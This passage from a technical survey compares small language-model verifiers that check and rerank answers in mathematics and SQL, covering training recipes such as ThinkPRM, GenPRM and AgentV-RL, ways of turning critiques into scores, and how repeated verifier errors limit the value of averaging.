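The researchers began with PRM800K, a public collection of model-written mathematics solutions in which people labelled each step right or wrong. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, critiqued these solutions without seeing the labels. They kept a critique only if it agreed with the human label on every step, followed the required format and stayed within 4,096 tokens. They stopped at 1,000 critiques, which covered about 8,000 steps and were split almost evenly between correct and incorrect solutions. Fine-tuning the 1.5-billion-parameter model on these critiques took about half an hour on four graphics processors,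 and fine-tuning the 14-billion-parameter model took an hour and a half on a single processor.

The table gives scores on one of the two olympiad-level sets, where random guessing scores 39.1. The other set shows the same pattern.

| Verifier size | Score when prompted | Unusable outputs | Score after fine-tuning | Unusable outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 5.0 | 51.4% | 76.3 | 1.4% |
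| 7 billion | 44.8 | 18.2% | 73.4 | 1.1% |
| 14 billion | 72.8 | 13.3% | 87.3 | 2.3% |
| 32 billion | 50.6 | 7.9% | 73.1 | 15.1% |

The smallest model improved greatly. A thousand examples are too few to teach much mathematics, so it probably already had most of the necessary ability and learned how to apply it to checking and when to stop. Size mattered less than one might expect, since the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier slightly outperformed the 7-billion one. The largest model continued to produce many unusable outputs, which Khalifa and colleagues attribute to LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by adjusting only a small set of added parameters.

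The evidence about choosing answers is thinner, and the generator was larger than the verifier in only some of the tests. On 86 graduate-level physics questions, ThinkPRM chose among answers from a 32-billion-parameter generator. It beat a discriminative verifier built on the same base model by 8 percentage points, or about seven questions, even though that verifier had trained on all 712,000 step labels in PRM800K. The 1.5-billion-parameter ThinkPRM also guided a 3-billion-parameter generator on 100 competition problems by scoring possible next steps, and beat its discriminative counterpart by about 5 points. In the main reranking test on competition mathematics, however, ThinkPRM-14B scored answers from a generator of its own size.

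Even when the generator had more parameters than the verifier, it may not have been better at math, because the generators were ordinary instruction-following models, while the verifiers came from models trained to reason at length. These results show that a small reasoning model can help a larger model that lacks this training, but grading a larger reasoning model's answers would be harder.

Khalifa and colleagues also tried filtering critiques by the final verdict alone, as in the original GenRM recipe. This kept about twice as many critiques, 128,000 instead of 65,000, but produced a clearly worse 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. Lee and colleagues had found the opposite outside mathematics. The results may differ because Khalifa and colleagues tested their verifier by using it to guide a search, which needs a reliable judgement of each step, whereas reranking needs only one judgement of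 the whole answer.

Training on all 65,000 step-filtered critiques further improved reranking on competition mathematics but made the verifier somewhat worse on other subjects. The smaller set may be better for a verifier used on a mix of subjects.

### Labelling steps by machine and checking them with code

ThinkPRM needed people to label the steps. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, did without them, and also trained their verifiers to check steps by writing and running Python. They started from reasoning models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters and built the training data as follows:

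1. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 7,500 competition problems many times over, writing each solution in numbered steps.
2. A second 7-billion-parameter model completed each solution from each step onwards, 32 to 128 times. The share of completions that reached the right answer served as an estimate of how promising the solution was at that point.
3. The researchers divided the share after each step by the share before it, and labelled the step correct if the result was at least 0.8.
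4. QwQ-32B analysed each step and wrote a short program to check it. After seeing the program's output, it continued its analysis.
5. The researchers discarded a solution if QwQ-32B disagreed with the label on any step. This removed about half of the data and left 23,000 examples.

The third step catches mistakes that the simpler, usual rule would miss. Suppose that 60% of completions succeed before a certain reasoning step and 45% succeed after it. The ratio is 0.75, so the step counts as wrong. The usual rule would count it as correct because some completions still reach the right answer. The new rule raised the 7-billion-parameter verifier's average score from 73.2 to 75.2. The threshold needs to be below 1, however, since requiring a ratio of at least 1 lowered the score to 72.3.

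These scores come from ProcessBench, where the verifier has to find the first wrong step or confirm that there is none. Khalifa and colleagues scored a single judgement of each solution, which is an easier task, so their numbers aren't comparable. With one critique per solution, the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier scored 57.3, and averaging eight critiques raised this to 63.4, just above GPT-4o's 61.9. The same averaging raised the 7-billion-parameter verifier's score from 75.2 to 80.5, above the 78.3 scored by a discriminative verifier with 72 billion parameters.

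Most of the improvement came from reasoning in words. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same data to answer immediately, without reasoning or code, scored 60.0. With eight critiques per solution, a version trained only to write and run code scored 69.6, a version trained only to reason in words scored 78.8, and the full system, which did both, scored 80.5, only 1.7 points more than reasoning in words alone.

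Zhao and colleagues tested reranking with generators of 7 and 12 billion parameters, and GenPRM chose better answers than the other step-scoring verifiers for both. They also tested the 7-billion-parameter verifier as a critic rather than a scorer, with the larger generator revising its answers in response to the criticism. One round of revision raised the generator's average on four mathematics benchmarks from 48.9% to 53.8%, compared with 51.2% when the criticism came from an untrained reasoning model of the same size as the verifier.

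### Rewarding correct verdicts

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentV-RL*, trained a verifier by reinforcement learning and let it run code. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who wrote *Generative Verifiers*.) The verifier checks each answer in two passes, first working forward from the question to test whether each step follows, then backward from the conclusion to test whether everything it depends on holds. In each pass, it plans its checks, carries them out with up to three runs of Python and gives a verdict. The answer's score is the average from the two passes.

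To build the training data, the researchers had a 7-billion-parameter model solve each question eight times. They kept only questions with both right and wrong solutions, so a verifier could not succeed just by recognising which questions were hard. A language model then wrote example checks, and the researchers kept those that reached the correct verdict. The verifier learned from 15,000 of these examples before starting reinforcement learning on another 50,000 samples.

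During reinforcement learning, the verifier critiques the same solution eight times. Each critique earns a reward of +1 if its verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each reward with the others in its group. In its standard form, the comparison is:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_8)}$$

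A positive value of A makes similar critiques more likely, and a negative value makes them less likely. If six of the eight verdicts are correct, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so A is about +0.58 for each correct critique and about −1.73 for each incorrect one.

If all eight verdicts agree, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator is zero for every critique and the group gives no reason to prefer one over another. The researchers drop such groups and use the computation on solutions where the verdicts differ.

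This also limits what the method can teach. When a verifier accepts a wrong solution all eight times, that solution drops out of training along with the easy ones. Reinforcement learning can make a verifier do more consistently what it already does some of the time, but mistakes the verifier always makes provide no direct training signal.

The table shows how often each verifier led to a correct answer when choosing among 128 solutions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter generator.

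| Verifier | MATH500 | GSM8K | Gaokao 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, prompted | 45.2% | 81.7% | 35.6% | 30.0% |
| Llama, 8 billion, AgentV-RL | 60.6% | 90.7% | 47.0% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, prompted | 72.4% | 92.2% | 51.9% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, AgentV-RL | 79.0% | 93.3% | 57.4% | 53.3% |
| Discriminative step scorer, 7 billion | 70.2% | 95.4% | 54.3% | 46.7% |

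The generator's first attempts on MATH500 were right about 47% of the time, so picking answers with the prompted Llama model was no better than picking at random. The prompted Qwen3 model, which can reason at length, was far better. With half as many parameters, it beat the trained Llama verifier on three of the four benchmarks, so choosing a good base model can matter more than training a poor one.

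*AgentV-RL* reports a headline improvement of 25 points over a discriminative scorer on MATH500. The improvement over the same Qwen3 model with an ordinary prompt is 6.6 points, which includes the effects of the two-pass procedure and the code as well as the training. The gain on AIME is larger in points, but it amounts to only five more correct answers out of 30 questions. The paper does not compare the method with a majority vote. The full procedure also writes more than three times as many tokens per answer as the prompted model.

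The 4-billion-parameter verifier is smaller than the generator, but the 8-billion-parameter one is not. Qwen3 is also newer than the generator and very probably better at math, despite its size. A fairer test used Qwen3-8B as the generator, which is from the same family as the 4-billion-parameter verifier and twice its size. On programming problems, the trained verifier judged 70.9% of the generator's answers correctly, compared with 57.1% for the untrained version. On 150 questions that required combining facts from several documents, the trained version judged 66.0% correctly and the untrained version 40.0%. The trained verifier could search the web for those questions, which may explain much of the difference. These figures measure the accuracy of single verdicts, not of the answers a reranker would return.

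### What tools add for very small models

Code added little to the larger verifiers. Without it, the trained Qwen3 verifier would have scored 77.4% on MATH500 instead of 79.0%. The benefit is much greater for models with around a billion parameters.

In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) asked Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to check sums of several three-digit numbers. As the sums grew longer, the larger model stayed accurate while the smaller one became much less accurate. Letting the smaller model write and run code removed most of the difference.

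They explain this as a problem of memory. To check whether a + b = c for all numbers a and b below M, a model faces on the order of M³ possible statements. They use an earlier theorem about memorisation to argue that a nearly optimal learner must store information that grows at least in proportion to M³, but needs to store none if it has a tool that always adds correctly. The experiment is better evidence than the theorem, because the argument treats every sum as a separate fact, and a model that had learned to carry digits would not need to memorise them all.

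Their method, also called T1, puts a filter in front of the ordinary verifier. The small model turns the solution's calculations into code, runs it and rejects the solution if the results disagree. The system then returns the highest-scoring solution that survives:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1, \ldots, y_N\}} f(x, y) \times r(x, y)$$

The filter f is 0 for a rejected solution and 1 otherwise, and r is the verifier's score. For factual questions, the model can search a collection of documents instead of running code. The small models learned to use the filter from examples supplied by GPT-4o-mini, a larger model.

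On competition mathematics, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that generated 64 solutions and judged them with this method beat a single answer from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A 1-billion-parameter verifier with the filter also did better than an 8-billion-parameter one without it, and the code added only about 14% to the tokens spent on checking. But the generator was also one of these very small models, so T1 doesn't show that the filter would help a small model judge a larger one. A larger generator probably makes fewer arithmetic errors, so the filter would have fewer to catch.

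The filter helped most with algebra, number theory and counting, but it made results worse in geometry and on the hardest problems. In the cable-bill example, it would catch a solution that calculated $60 − $26 as $44. It would probably pass the solution that overlooked "each", because its arithmetic is correct ($60 − $10 − $8 = $42).

A filter can also reject correct solutions, and the second stage can't bring them back. Kang and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which half of the generator's answers are correct and the verifier either accepts or rejects each one. If the system chooses between two answers and breaks ties at random, the chance that it returns a correct one works out as:

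$$\frac{1 + \text{true positive rate} + \text{true negative rate}}{4}$$

With a true positive rate of 90% and a true negative rate of 60%, this is 62.5%. A filter that raises the true negative rate to 80% increases it to 67.5%. If the same filter also lowers the true positive rate to 70%, the result is 62.5% again.

### Choosing a route

It makes sense to start by prompting the best small reasoning model available and testing it on a few hundred labelled answers from the generator it will judge. Collecting several verdicts on each answer will show how consistent the model is. If nearly all of its outputs are usable and its choices clearly beat a majority vote, prompting may be enough. An older model that doesn't reason at length is worth replacing before anyone tries training it.

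Fine-tuning is the better choice when many outputs are unusable or when small edits to the prompt change the results. For mathematics, about a thousand carefully filtered critiques and a few hours on one GPU can be enough. This is a sensible default for models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

Reinforcement learning is worth considering if the fine-tuned verifier still changes its verdict on many answers when it judges them repeatedly, since it can learn from those cases. This training needs far more resources than fine-tuning. Zhang, Fu and colleagues, for example, used 50,000 samples and 32 high-end processors. If the verifier is consistently wrong, a stronger base model is more likely to help, or a tool if the mistakes are in arithmetic or recall.

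For open-ended tasks with no labelled answers, an existing trained scorer is the first choice if one suits the material. If none does, FLIP can at least rank off-topic responses lower.

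## Turning written reasoning into a score

A verifier outputs text, but a reranker needs numbers to sort the answers. The same critique can yield quite different scores depending on how the system converts it into a number.

### The prompt and the verdict

The prompt contains the question, the answer to judge and an instruction to reason before deciding. It should also fix the form of the verdict so that a program can find it, because the several hundred words of reasoning before it may contain "yes", "no" and "correct" many times. The GenRM verifiers of Zhang and colleagues use a fixed closing question and a one-word answer. Anjum, who had a small reasoning model grade database queries, asked for the verdict in JSON, a text format for labelled data, with a single true-or-false field called "correct". Anjum also told the model not to write its own query, to keep it from solving the problem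 again.

### Reading a single verdict

The simplest score is 1 if the verifier answers Yes and 0 if it answers No. This needs only the verifier's text output, so it works with any model. But a low-confidence Yes counts as much as a high-confidence one, and if the verifier accepts three answers out of five, the reranker has to pick among the three at random.

Before a language model outputs a token, it computes a probability for every token it could output. A system that can see these probabilities can use the probability of "Yes" at the point where the verdict comes. For a question x and an answer y, the score is:

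$$r(x, y) = p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v, I)$$

Here v is the critique that the model has just written, and I is the closing question.

The model may divide its probability between variants such as "Yes" and "yes", and give some to tokens that are not verdicts at all. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, correct for this by adding up the variants and dividing by the total for both verdicts:

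$$r = \frac{P(\text{Yes variants})}{P(\text{Yes variants}) + P(\text{No variants})}$$

Suppose the Yes variants have a total probability of 0.30, the No variants have 0.10, and the rest is on formatting tokens. Dividing the Yes total by the combined Yes and No total gives a score of 0.75 instead of 0.30. Their verifier writes no reasoning, but the same correction works when a verifier writes a critique before answering Yes or No.

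The probability of "Yes" is less informative after a critique than it looks, because the model's reasoning has usually settled the verdict by then and the value tends to be close to 0 or 1. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured how explaining first narrows the distribution of a judge's ratings on a scale from 1 to 9. (They are a different group from the Wang and colleagues who proposed FLIP.) With the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's rating distribution was 0.101 when it rated responses immediately and 0.060 when it explained itself first. The probability of "Yes" therefore mostly reflects how clearly this critique points to a verdict, not whether another critique of the same answer would have reached the same one.

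### Averaging several critiques

Sampling several critiques fills that gap. Zhang and colleagues sample K of them and average the probabilities:

$$r_K(x, y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v_i, I)$$

They call this majority voting, although it averages probabilities instead of counting verdicts. On GSM8K, averaging over two critiques was enough to beat a single critique made up of the model's most probable tokens.

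In the cable-bill example, answer 2, the wrong $42 answer, got a score of 0.61 from one critique. Suppose the verifier writes three more critiques of it (the figures are again made up).

| Critique | What it does | Verdict | Probability of Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks the arithmetic, overlooks "each" | Yes | 0.61 |
| 2 | Notices that each service costs $10 | No | 0.02 |
| 3 | Solves the problem again and gets $34 | No | 0.05 |
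| 4 | Checks the arithmetic, overlooks "each" | Yes | 0.92 |

The average is (0.61 + 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.92) / 4 = 0.40. Counting verdicts instead gives two out of four, or 0.50. If the system had sampled only the fourth critique, this answer would have scored 0.92, close to the correct answer's 0.93.

Averaging takes K times as much computation, and it only reduces errors that vary between critiques. If the verifier misses the word "each" every time, the average will be as wrong as any single score. The mean also hides how much the critiques disagreed. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a solution divides 90 minutes by 7.5 hours without converting the units, and its average score over 32 critiques is 0.2498. Eight confident approvals and 24 confident rejections would produce that score, but so would 32 critiques that all leaned towards No, so the individual scores are worth storing along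 with the mean.

### Ratings from 1 to 10

The prompt can also ask for a rating instead of a Yes or No. Ratings suit open-ended work, where answers can be partly right, but models tend to reuse the same few. When Wang and colleagues took the Llama model's most probable rating, without a written explanation, both responses received the same rating in 35% of pairs. Extending the scale from 9 levels to 99 only reduced the share of ties to 24%.

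A better remedy is to use the expected rating, which weights each possible rating g by its probability:

$$r = \sum_{g} g \cdot p_\theta(g \mid x, y, v)$$

If the model gives 8 a probability of 0.6, 7 a probability of 0.3 and 9 a probability of 0.1, the expected rating is 7.8. Another answer whose most probable rating is also 8 will almost certainly have a slightly different expected rating, so the two no longer tie.

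In Wang and colleagues' tests, the expected score beat the most probable score in 92 of 120 comparisons, but the benefit was smaller when the judge wrote out its reasoning first. On RewardBench, where the judge has to prefer the better of two responses, using the expected score raised the Llama model's accuracy from 72.2% to 79.3% without an explanation and from 69.6% to 72.7% with one. The explanations lowered accuracy with both scoring methods. However, this judge was an ordinary chat model that wrote brief explanations, so the result may not apply to a model trained to reason at length.

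Counting ties as failures can exaggerate the advantage of expected ratings over whole-number ratings. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate two attempts at speeding up a database query, only one of which was correct, and repeated the test 100 times. With whole-number ratings from 1 to 5, the correct attempt scored higher 12 times and the two tied 88 times. With expected ratings on the same scale, the correct attempt scored higher 69 times and the wrong one 31 times. With expected ratings on a 20-level scale, the correct attempt scored higher 77 times. But a reranker can settle ties with a coin toss, so whole-number ratings would pick the correct attempt about 56 times out of 100. Expected ratings still help here, but by much less than comparing 69 with 12 suggests.

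### When the interface hides probabilities

Someone who runs a small open-weight verifier on their own hardware can read every token probability, but commercial interfaces may return only a few or none. In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through an interface that listed the five most probable tokens. If "Yes" was on the list, they used its probability as the score. If only "No" was there, they used one minus its probability, and if neither was there, they used 0.

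Without probabilities, the system can sample several critiques and use the share that end in Yes as the score. Four critiques allow only five possible scores, so ties will be common. More critiques give a finer scale but take more compute.

Kwok and colleagues tried a workaround with GPT-5.5, whose interface hides token probabilities. GPT-5.5 compared two attempts at a command-line task in writing, then Gemini 2.5 Flash read the comparison and supplied expected ratings. The correct attempt scored higher in 80.1% of pairs, against 74.9% with GPT-5.5's own whole-number ratings. But the whole-number ratings tied in another 10.9% of pairs, which Kwok and colleagues counted as failures. Breaking these ties at random would bring GPT-5.5 to about 80.3%. With 16 ratings per attempt, the same correction puts GPT-5.5 at 81.6% and the workaround at 81.2%. The second model therefore seems to add no accuracy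 beyond what random tie-breaking would.

### Combining verdicts on steps

If a verifier scores every step of a solution, the system has several scores to combine. Suppose the five steps of the $42 solution receive 0.98, 0.97, 0.10, 0.85 and 0.90, where the third step doesn't account for "each".

- The minimum is 0.10. It catches the mistake, but one mistakenly low score is enough to sink a correct solution, and a long solution has more chances of getting one.
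- The product is 0.07. It treats the scores as independent chances that each step is right, which penalises length. Ten steps at 0.95 give 0.60, while three steps at 0.95 give 0.86.
- The last step's score is 0.90, which misses the mistake, because the final subtraction is correct. This rule works only if the verifier has learned to make its last score cover everything before it.

Singh and colleagues tested whole-answer scoring and taking the lowest step score, using 27-billion-parameter verifiers that judged whether translations of problems into formal logic were faithful. They measured AUROC, the chance that a faithful translation scores higher than an unfaithful one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Scoring the whole translation by the probability of "Yes" reached an AUROC of 0.983. Scoring each step and taking the minimum reached 0.827 or 0.633, depending on how they labelled the steps for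 training. The step-scoring verifiers also used a separate output layer, and a similar change lowered the AUROC for whole-translation scoring to about 0.92, so the minimum rule doesn't explain the whole gap. For reranking, a single verdict on the whole answer is the safer default.

### A small reasoning model grading database queries

Anjum's study combined these choices in a working reranker. The task was to translate English questions, such as "What are all distinct countries where singers above age 20 are from?", into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The 400 questions came from Spider, a public dataset, with 100 at each of four difficulty levels. A generator sampled five queries per question, and the system returned the one with the highest score.

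The verifier was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that learned to reason from the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. It wrote one critique of each query, and a program turned the critique into a score as follows:

1. Find the "correct" field in the JSON at the end of the output.
2. Read the value, true or false, and calculate the probability ρ that the model gave it.
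3. Use ρ as the score if the value is true, and 1 − ρ if it is false. A "false" with probability 0.9 therefore scores 0.1.
4. If there is no value, use −0.5.

Since real scores lie between 0 and 1, the default ranks a query with no verdict below every query that has one, including those the verifier confidently rejected. If the verifier more often runs out of tokens before reaching a verdict on long queries, the system will tend to pass over correct long ones.

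The default would distort the score more when averaged with other scores. In the K = 4 example, if the fourth critique had stopped before its verdict, counting it as −0.5 would give an average of 0.045, while leaving it out would give 0.23. It is better to leave out such a critique or sample a replacement, and the system can keep the default for answers that never receive a verdict.

Anjum compared the reasoning model with five non-reasoning models, whose scores were the probability of "Yes" as the next token. The table shows how often the chosen query returned the right result.

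| Verifier | Choosing among all five queries | After removing queries that fail to run |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | 53.2% | 56.5% |
| DeepSeek Coder, 1.3 billion | 52.5% | 56.0% |
| Stable Code, 3 billion | 53.7% | 57.3% |
| CodeLlama, 7 billion | 51.7% | 58.3% |
| CodeLlama, 13 billion | 54.0% | 58.3% |
| Reasoning model, 1.5 billion | 56.0% | 58.3% |

Running each query and discarding those that produced an error helped more than changing the verifier. With this check, the reasoning model's eight-question lead over the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama disappeared, and the top three verifiers all got 233 questions right. Even TinyLlama with the check did slightly better than the reasoning model without it.

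In a second test, the verifiers ranked a fixed set of queries that Chen and colleagues had already generated. The 13-billion-parameter model's first choice was correct for 58.5% of questions and the reasoning model's for 56.5%, again a difference of eight questions but in the opposite direction. The two models seem about equally good, which is a respectable result for the reasoning model because it has roughly a ninth of the parameters.

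### Token limits and missing verdicts

Anjum repeated the test on the fixed queries with different limits on critique length. The pair accuracy in the table is how often a correct query scored strictly higher than an incorrect one.

| Token limit | Missing verdicts | Pair accuracy | First choice correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 94.3% | 2.0% | 53.8% |
| 512 | 23.6% | 51.3% | 56.5% |
| 1,024 | 6.1% | 56.2% | 55.8% |
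| 2,048 | 5.9% | 56.0% | 55.5% |

With a limit of 256 tokens, the model almost never reached a verdict. Raising the limit above 1,024 made almost no difference, but the critiques became more repetitive. Someone setting up a verifier can find this plateau by raising the limit until the share of missing verdicts stops falling.

The last column is more worrying because the system's first choice was still correct for 53.8% of questions, even though 94.3% of verdicts were missing and nearly all the queries tied at −0.5. This is close to what the system could achieve with no verifier. At the best limit, the reasoning raised the figure by 2.75 percentage points, or 11 questions out of 400. Four of the five non-reasoning models scored between 54.0% and 54.8% on the same test, so they barely improved on 53.8% either.

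Pair accuracy fell to 2.0% because it counts ties as failures. The same rule distorts Anjum's comparison between probabilities and plain true-or-false verdicts. At 512 tokens, switching to plain verdicts lowered pair accuracy from 51.3% to 34.5% but slightly raised the share of questions where the first choice was correct, from 56.5% to 57.5%. When the system chose among the generator's five queries, it answered three fewer questions correctly with plain verdicts, or one fewer if it first removed the queries that failed to run. A system without access to token probabilities would therefore have lost very little here, as one would expect if the reasoning had usually determined the verdict.

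Adding the database's table and column names to the prompt did not help either, although the verifier needs them to check whether a query uses columns that exist. The share of missing verdicts rose from 6.1% to 19.2%, pair accuracy fell from 56.2% to 53.8%, and the first choice was correct for only two more questions. Anjum kept the limit at 1,024 tokens in both cases, so a higher limit might have recovered some of the missing verdicts.

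### A misleading comparison of F1 scores

Anjum also reports that the reasoning model's F1 score was up to 87% higher than CodeLlama-7B's. F1 combines the share of a class's members that a model finds with the share of its labels for that class that are right. *Macro* F1 averages F1 over the classes, here correct and incorrect queries. After queries that failed to run were removed, the reasoning model scored 69.29. All five other models scored 37.09 before and after.

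Five different models are unlikely to make exactly the same mistakes, but they would get the same score if each gave every query the same label. Suppose a share p of the queries really belong to that label. F1 is then 2p/(1 + p) for that class and 0 for the other, so the macro average is:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2p}{1+p} + 0\right) = \frac{p}{1+p}$$

This equals 0.3709 when p is about 0.59, which is a plausible split between correct and incorrect queries. One possible cause is the cut-off. If the non-reasoning models spread their probability over many tokens, "Yes" might never reach 0.5, and every query would count as incorrect even if the better ones had higher scores. This would not harm a reranker, which needs only the order of the scores.

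Chen and colleagues' results support this reading. Before fine-tuning, their CodeLlama models also had an F1 score of 37.1. After fine-tuning to answer Yes or No, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 60.3 and the 13-billion-parameter model 67.2, both above the 58.7 that Anjum's reasoning model scored before broken queries were removed. F1 is also a poor measure of ranking ability. GPT-4 Turbo scored only 54.9, yet it ranked the correct query higher in 76.5% of pairs, far more often than the reasoning model did.

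### Whether reranking helped at all

The main thing missing from Anjum's study is a baseline without reranking. Anjum also does not name the generator that wrote the five queries per question. CodeLlama-13B is the most likely candidate, because the study takes its framework from Chen and colleagues, who always used that model as the generator. If so, the verifier had about a ninth as many parameters as the generator.

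In Chen and colleagues' experiments, CodeLlama-13B answered 62.3% of the same 400 questions correctly with its most probable query. Sampling five queries and reranking them lowered accuracy to between 57.5% and 61.5%, depending on the verifier. Reranking improved on the single query only when the verifiers were also given the outcome of running each query, which raised accuracy to between 65.5% and 70.3%. The 62.3% isn't an exact baseline for Anjum's study, because Chen and colleagues gave the generator a worked example and sampled with more randomness.

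A comparison within Anjum's study supports the same conclusion. Stable Code, with 3 billion parameters, wrote a single query per question and got 57.8% right. Sampling five queries and reranking them with the reasoning model got 56.0%, and the best result with the check for broken queries was only two questions better than Stable Code's.

When the reasoning model wrote the queries itself, it got only 7.2% right, compared with 11.3% for TinyLlama. Anjum concludes that judging is easier for reasoning models than generating. But the two tasks have very different baselines, since a system with almost no verdicts could already pick a correct query more than half the time. The paper lists a limit of 300 tokens for generators, but one of its examples shows the reasoning model writing much more than that, so the limit may not have applied to that model. If it did, the model would often have run out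 of tokens before writing a query, and the 7.2% would be weak evidence of its ability to write SQL.

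## What the distribution of scores looks like

A histogram of a verifier's scores can show problems that a single accuracy figure does not. It requires a few hundred answers labelled correct or wrong, with each group plotted in a different colour.

### One verdict or many

If the verifier gives each answer one Yes or No verdict, the histogram of scores has two bars, at 0 and 1, and all the answers in a bar are tied. Suppose a pool contains four correct answers and four wrong ones, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. On average it accepts 3.6 correct answers and 1.6 wrong ones, so about five of the eight tie for first place.

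If the verifier critiques each answer K times and the score is the share of Yes verdicts, there are K + 1 possible scores. Each score estimates the answer's *acceptance probability* q, the chance that a fresh critique of that answer would end in Yes. The standard error of the estimate is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{K}}$$

If each critique independently has a probability q = 0.5 of giving a Yes verdict, the standard deviation of an answer's score is 0.18 with 8 critiques and 0.09 with 32. An answer with six Yes verdicts out of eight scores only 0.125 higher than an answer with five, so a second run could easily reverse their order.

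This noise can make the scores look informative when they aren't. If the verifier were only guessing, every answer would have q = 0.5, but with eight critiques per answer, the highest-scoring of eight answers would still score about 0.75 on average. Separate histograms for correct and wrong answers would reveal the guessing, because they would have the same shape.

### Errors that repeat

Averaging reduces only errors that vary between critiques, so it helps less the more often the verifier repeats the same errors. The table shows how often the highest-scoring answer in the pool of eight would be correct under three assumptions, with ties broken at random.

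| How the verifier errs | 1 critique | 8 critiques | 32 critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent across critiques | 71% | 99.8% | almost 100% |
| Every answer gets the same verdict every time | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| Wrong answers get the same verdict every time, but verdicts on correct answers vary | 71% | 53% | 17% |

In the first row, correct answers have scores around 0.9 and wrong ones around 0.4, and averaging soon separates them. In the second, the verifier always accepts the same 90% of correct answers and the same 40% of wrong ones. However many critiques it writes, the share of accepted answers that are correct stays at the 69% calculated earlier for these rates. (The table shows 71% because every pool here has exactly four correct answers.)

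The third row is worse because a wrong answer that always passes scores 1, while a correct answer gets 32 Yes verdicts in a row only about 3% of the time. Treating every score above 0.5 as a tie and picking at random among those answers would bring the 17% back up to about 74%. Real verifiers are unlikely to be this extreme, but a few wrong answers with perfect scores can make the results much worse.

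There is good evidence that errors repeat. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed verdicts from eight language-model judges on answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama generator. On MATH-500, the judges accepted 50.7% of wrong answers overall, and a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. If the judges had made errors independently at the overall rate, that share would have been about 15%.

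Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single one, with a randomly chosen judge each time, changed the share of questions answered correctly by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the accuracy of the selected answers by 1.2 points with pools of four answers and by 4.8 points with pools of 64. These figures show how much different models share mistakes. Repeated critiques from one small model probably agree even more.

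*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 84 of another model's most confident grading mistakes. Language-model judges repeated those mistakes in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Confident mistakes probably involve the most deceptive answers. Across all of that model's mistakes, the excess over the expected rate was smaller, at 8.6 to 34.2 percentage points depending on the dataset.

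A formula from survey statistics turns such agreement into an effective number of votes. If the errors of K critiques have an average correlation ρ, together they are worth about this many independent ones:

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) cites work by Kohli in which nine judges carried about as much information as two independent votes. That corresponds to a correlation, ρ, of about 0.44. At that level, 32 critiques are worth 2.2 independent ones, and adding more cannot raise this above 1/ρ, or about 2.3.

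Xin measured how strongly the errors of rule-based answer checkers correlate across different answers to the same question. Among eight answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter generator, the correlation was 0.53, so eight checks gave about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Part of the correlation may arise because some questions are harder than others.

*Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) reports a worse failure, in which majority voting lowered a 20-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 76.3% to 32.0% on one test of checking altered mathematics solutions. The paper attributes this to voting reinforcing a mistaken rule, but that cannot explain the whole drop. When the majority is wrong, at most half of the individual verdicts can be right. If the majority is right 32% of the time, individual verdicts are therefore right at most 66% of the time, which is below the 76.3% measured without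 voting. Something else probably differed between the two runs, such as the sampling settings.

Anyone can test a verifier for repeated errors by having it critique a set of known wrong answers eight times each. If it accepts 40% of wrong answers on each critique and its errors are independent, fewer than one wrong answer in a thousand will get eight Yes verdicts. If a tenth of the wrong answers get eight Yes verdicts, more critiques won't fix those errors.

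### Comparing answers to the same question

A histogram that combines scores from many questions can make a useless verifier look good. Suppose a verifier scores four answers to an easy question and four to a hard one.

| Question | Scores of correct answers | Scores of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Hard | 0.20 | 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 |

In the combined histogram, three of the four correct answers have scores near the top of the range, and three of the four wrong ones have scores near the bottom. But the system would get only one of the two questions right, the same as random picks would on average. It would return the 0.95 answer to the easy question, which is correct, and the 0.25 answer to the hard one, which is wrong.

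AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this separation as the chance that a correct answer outscores a wrong one. Ties count as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{correct}} > s_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{correct}} = s_{\text{wrong}})$$

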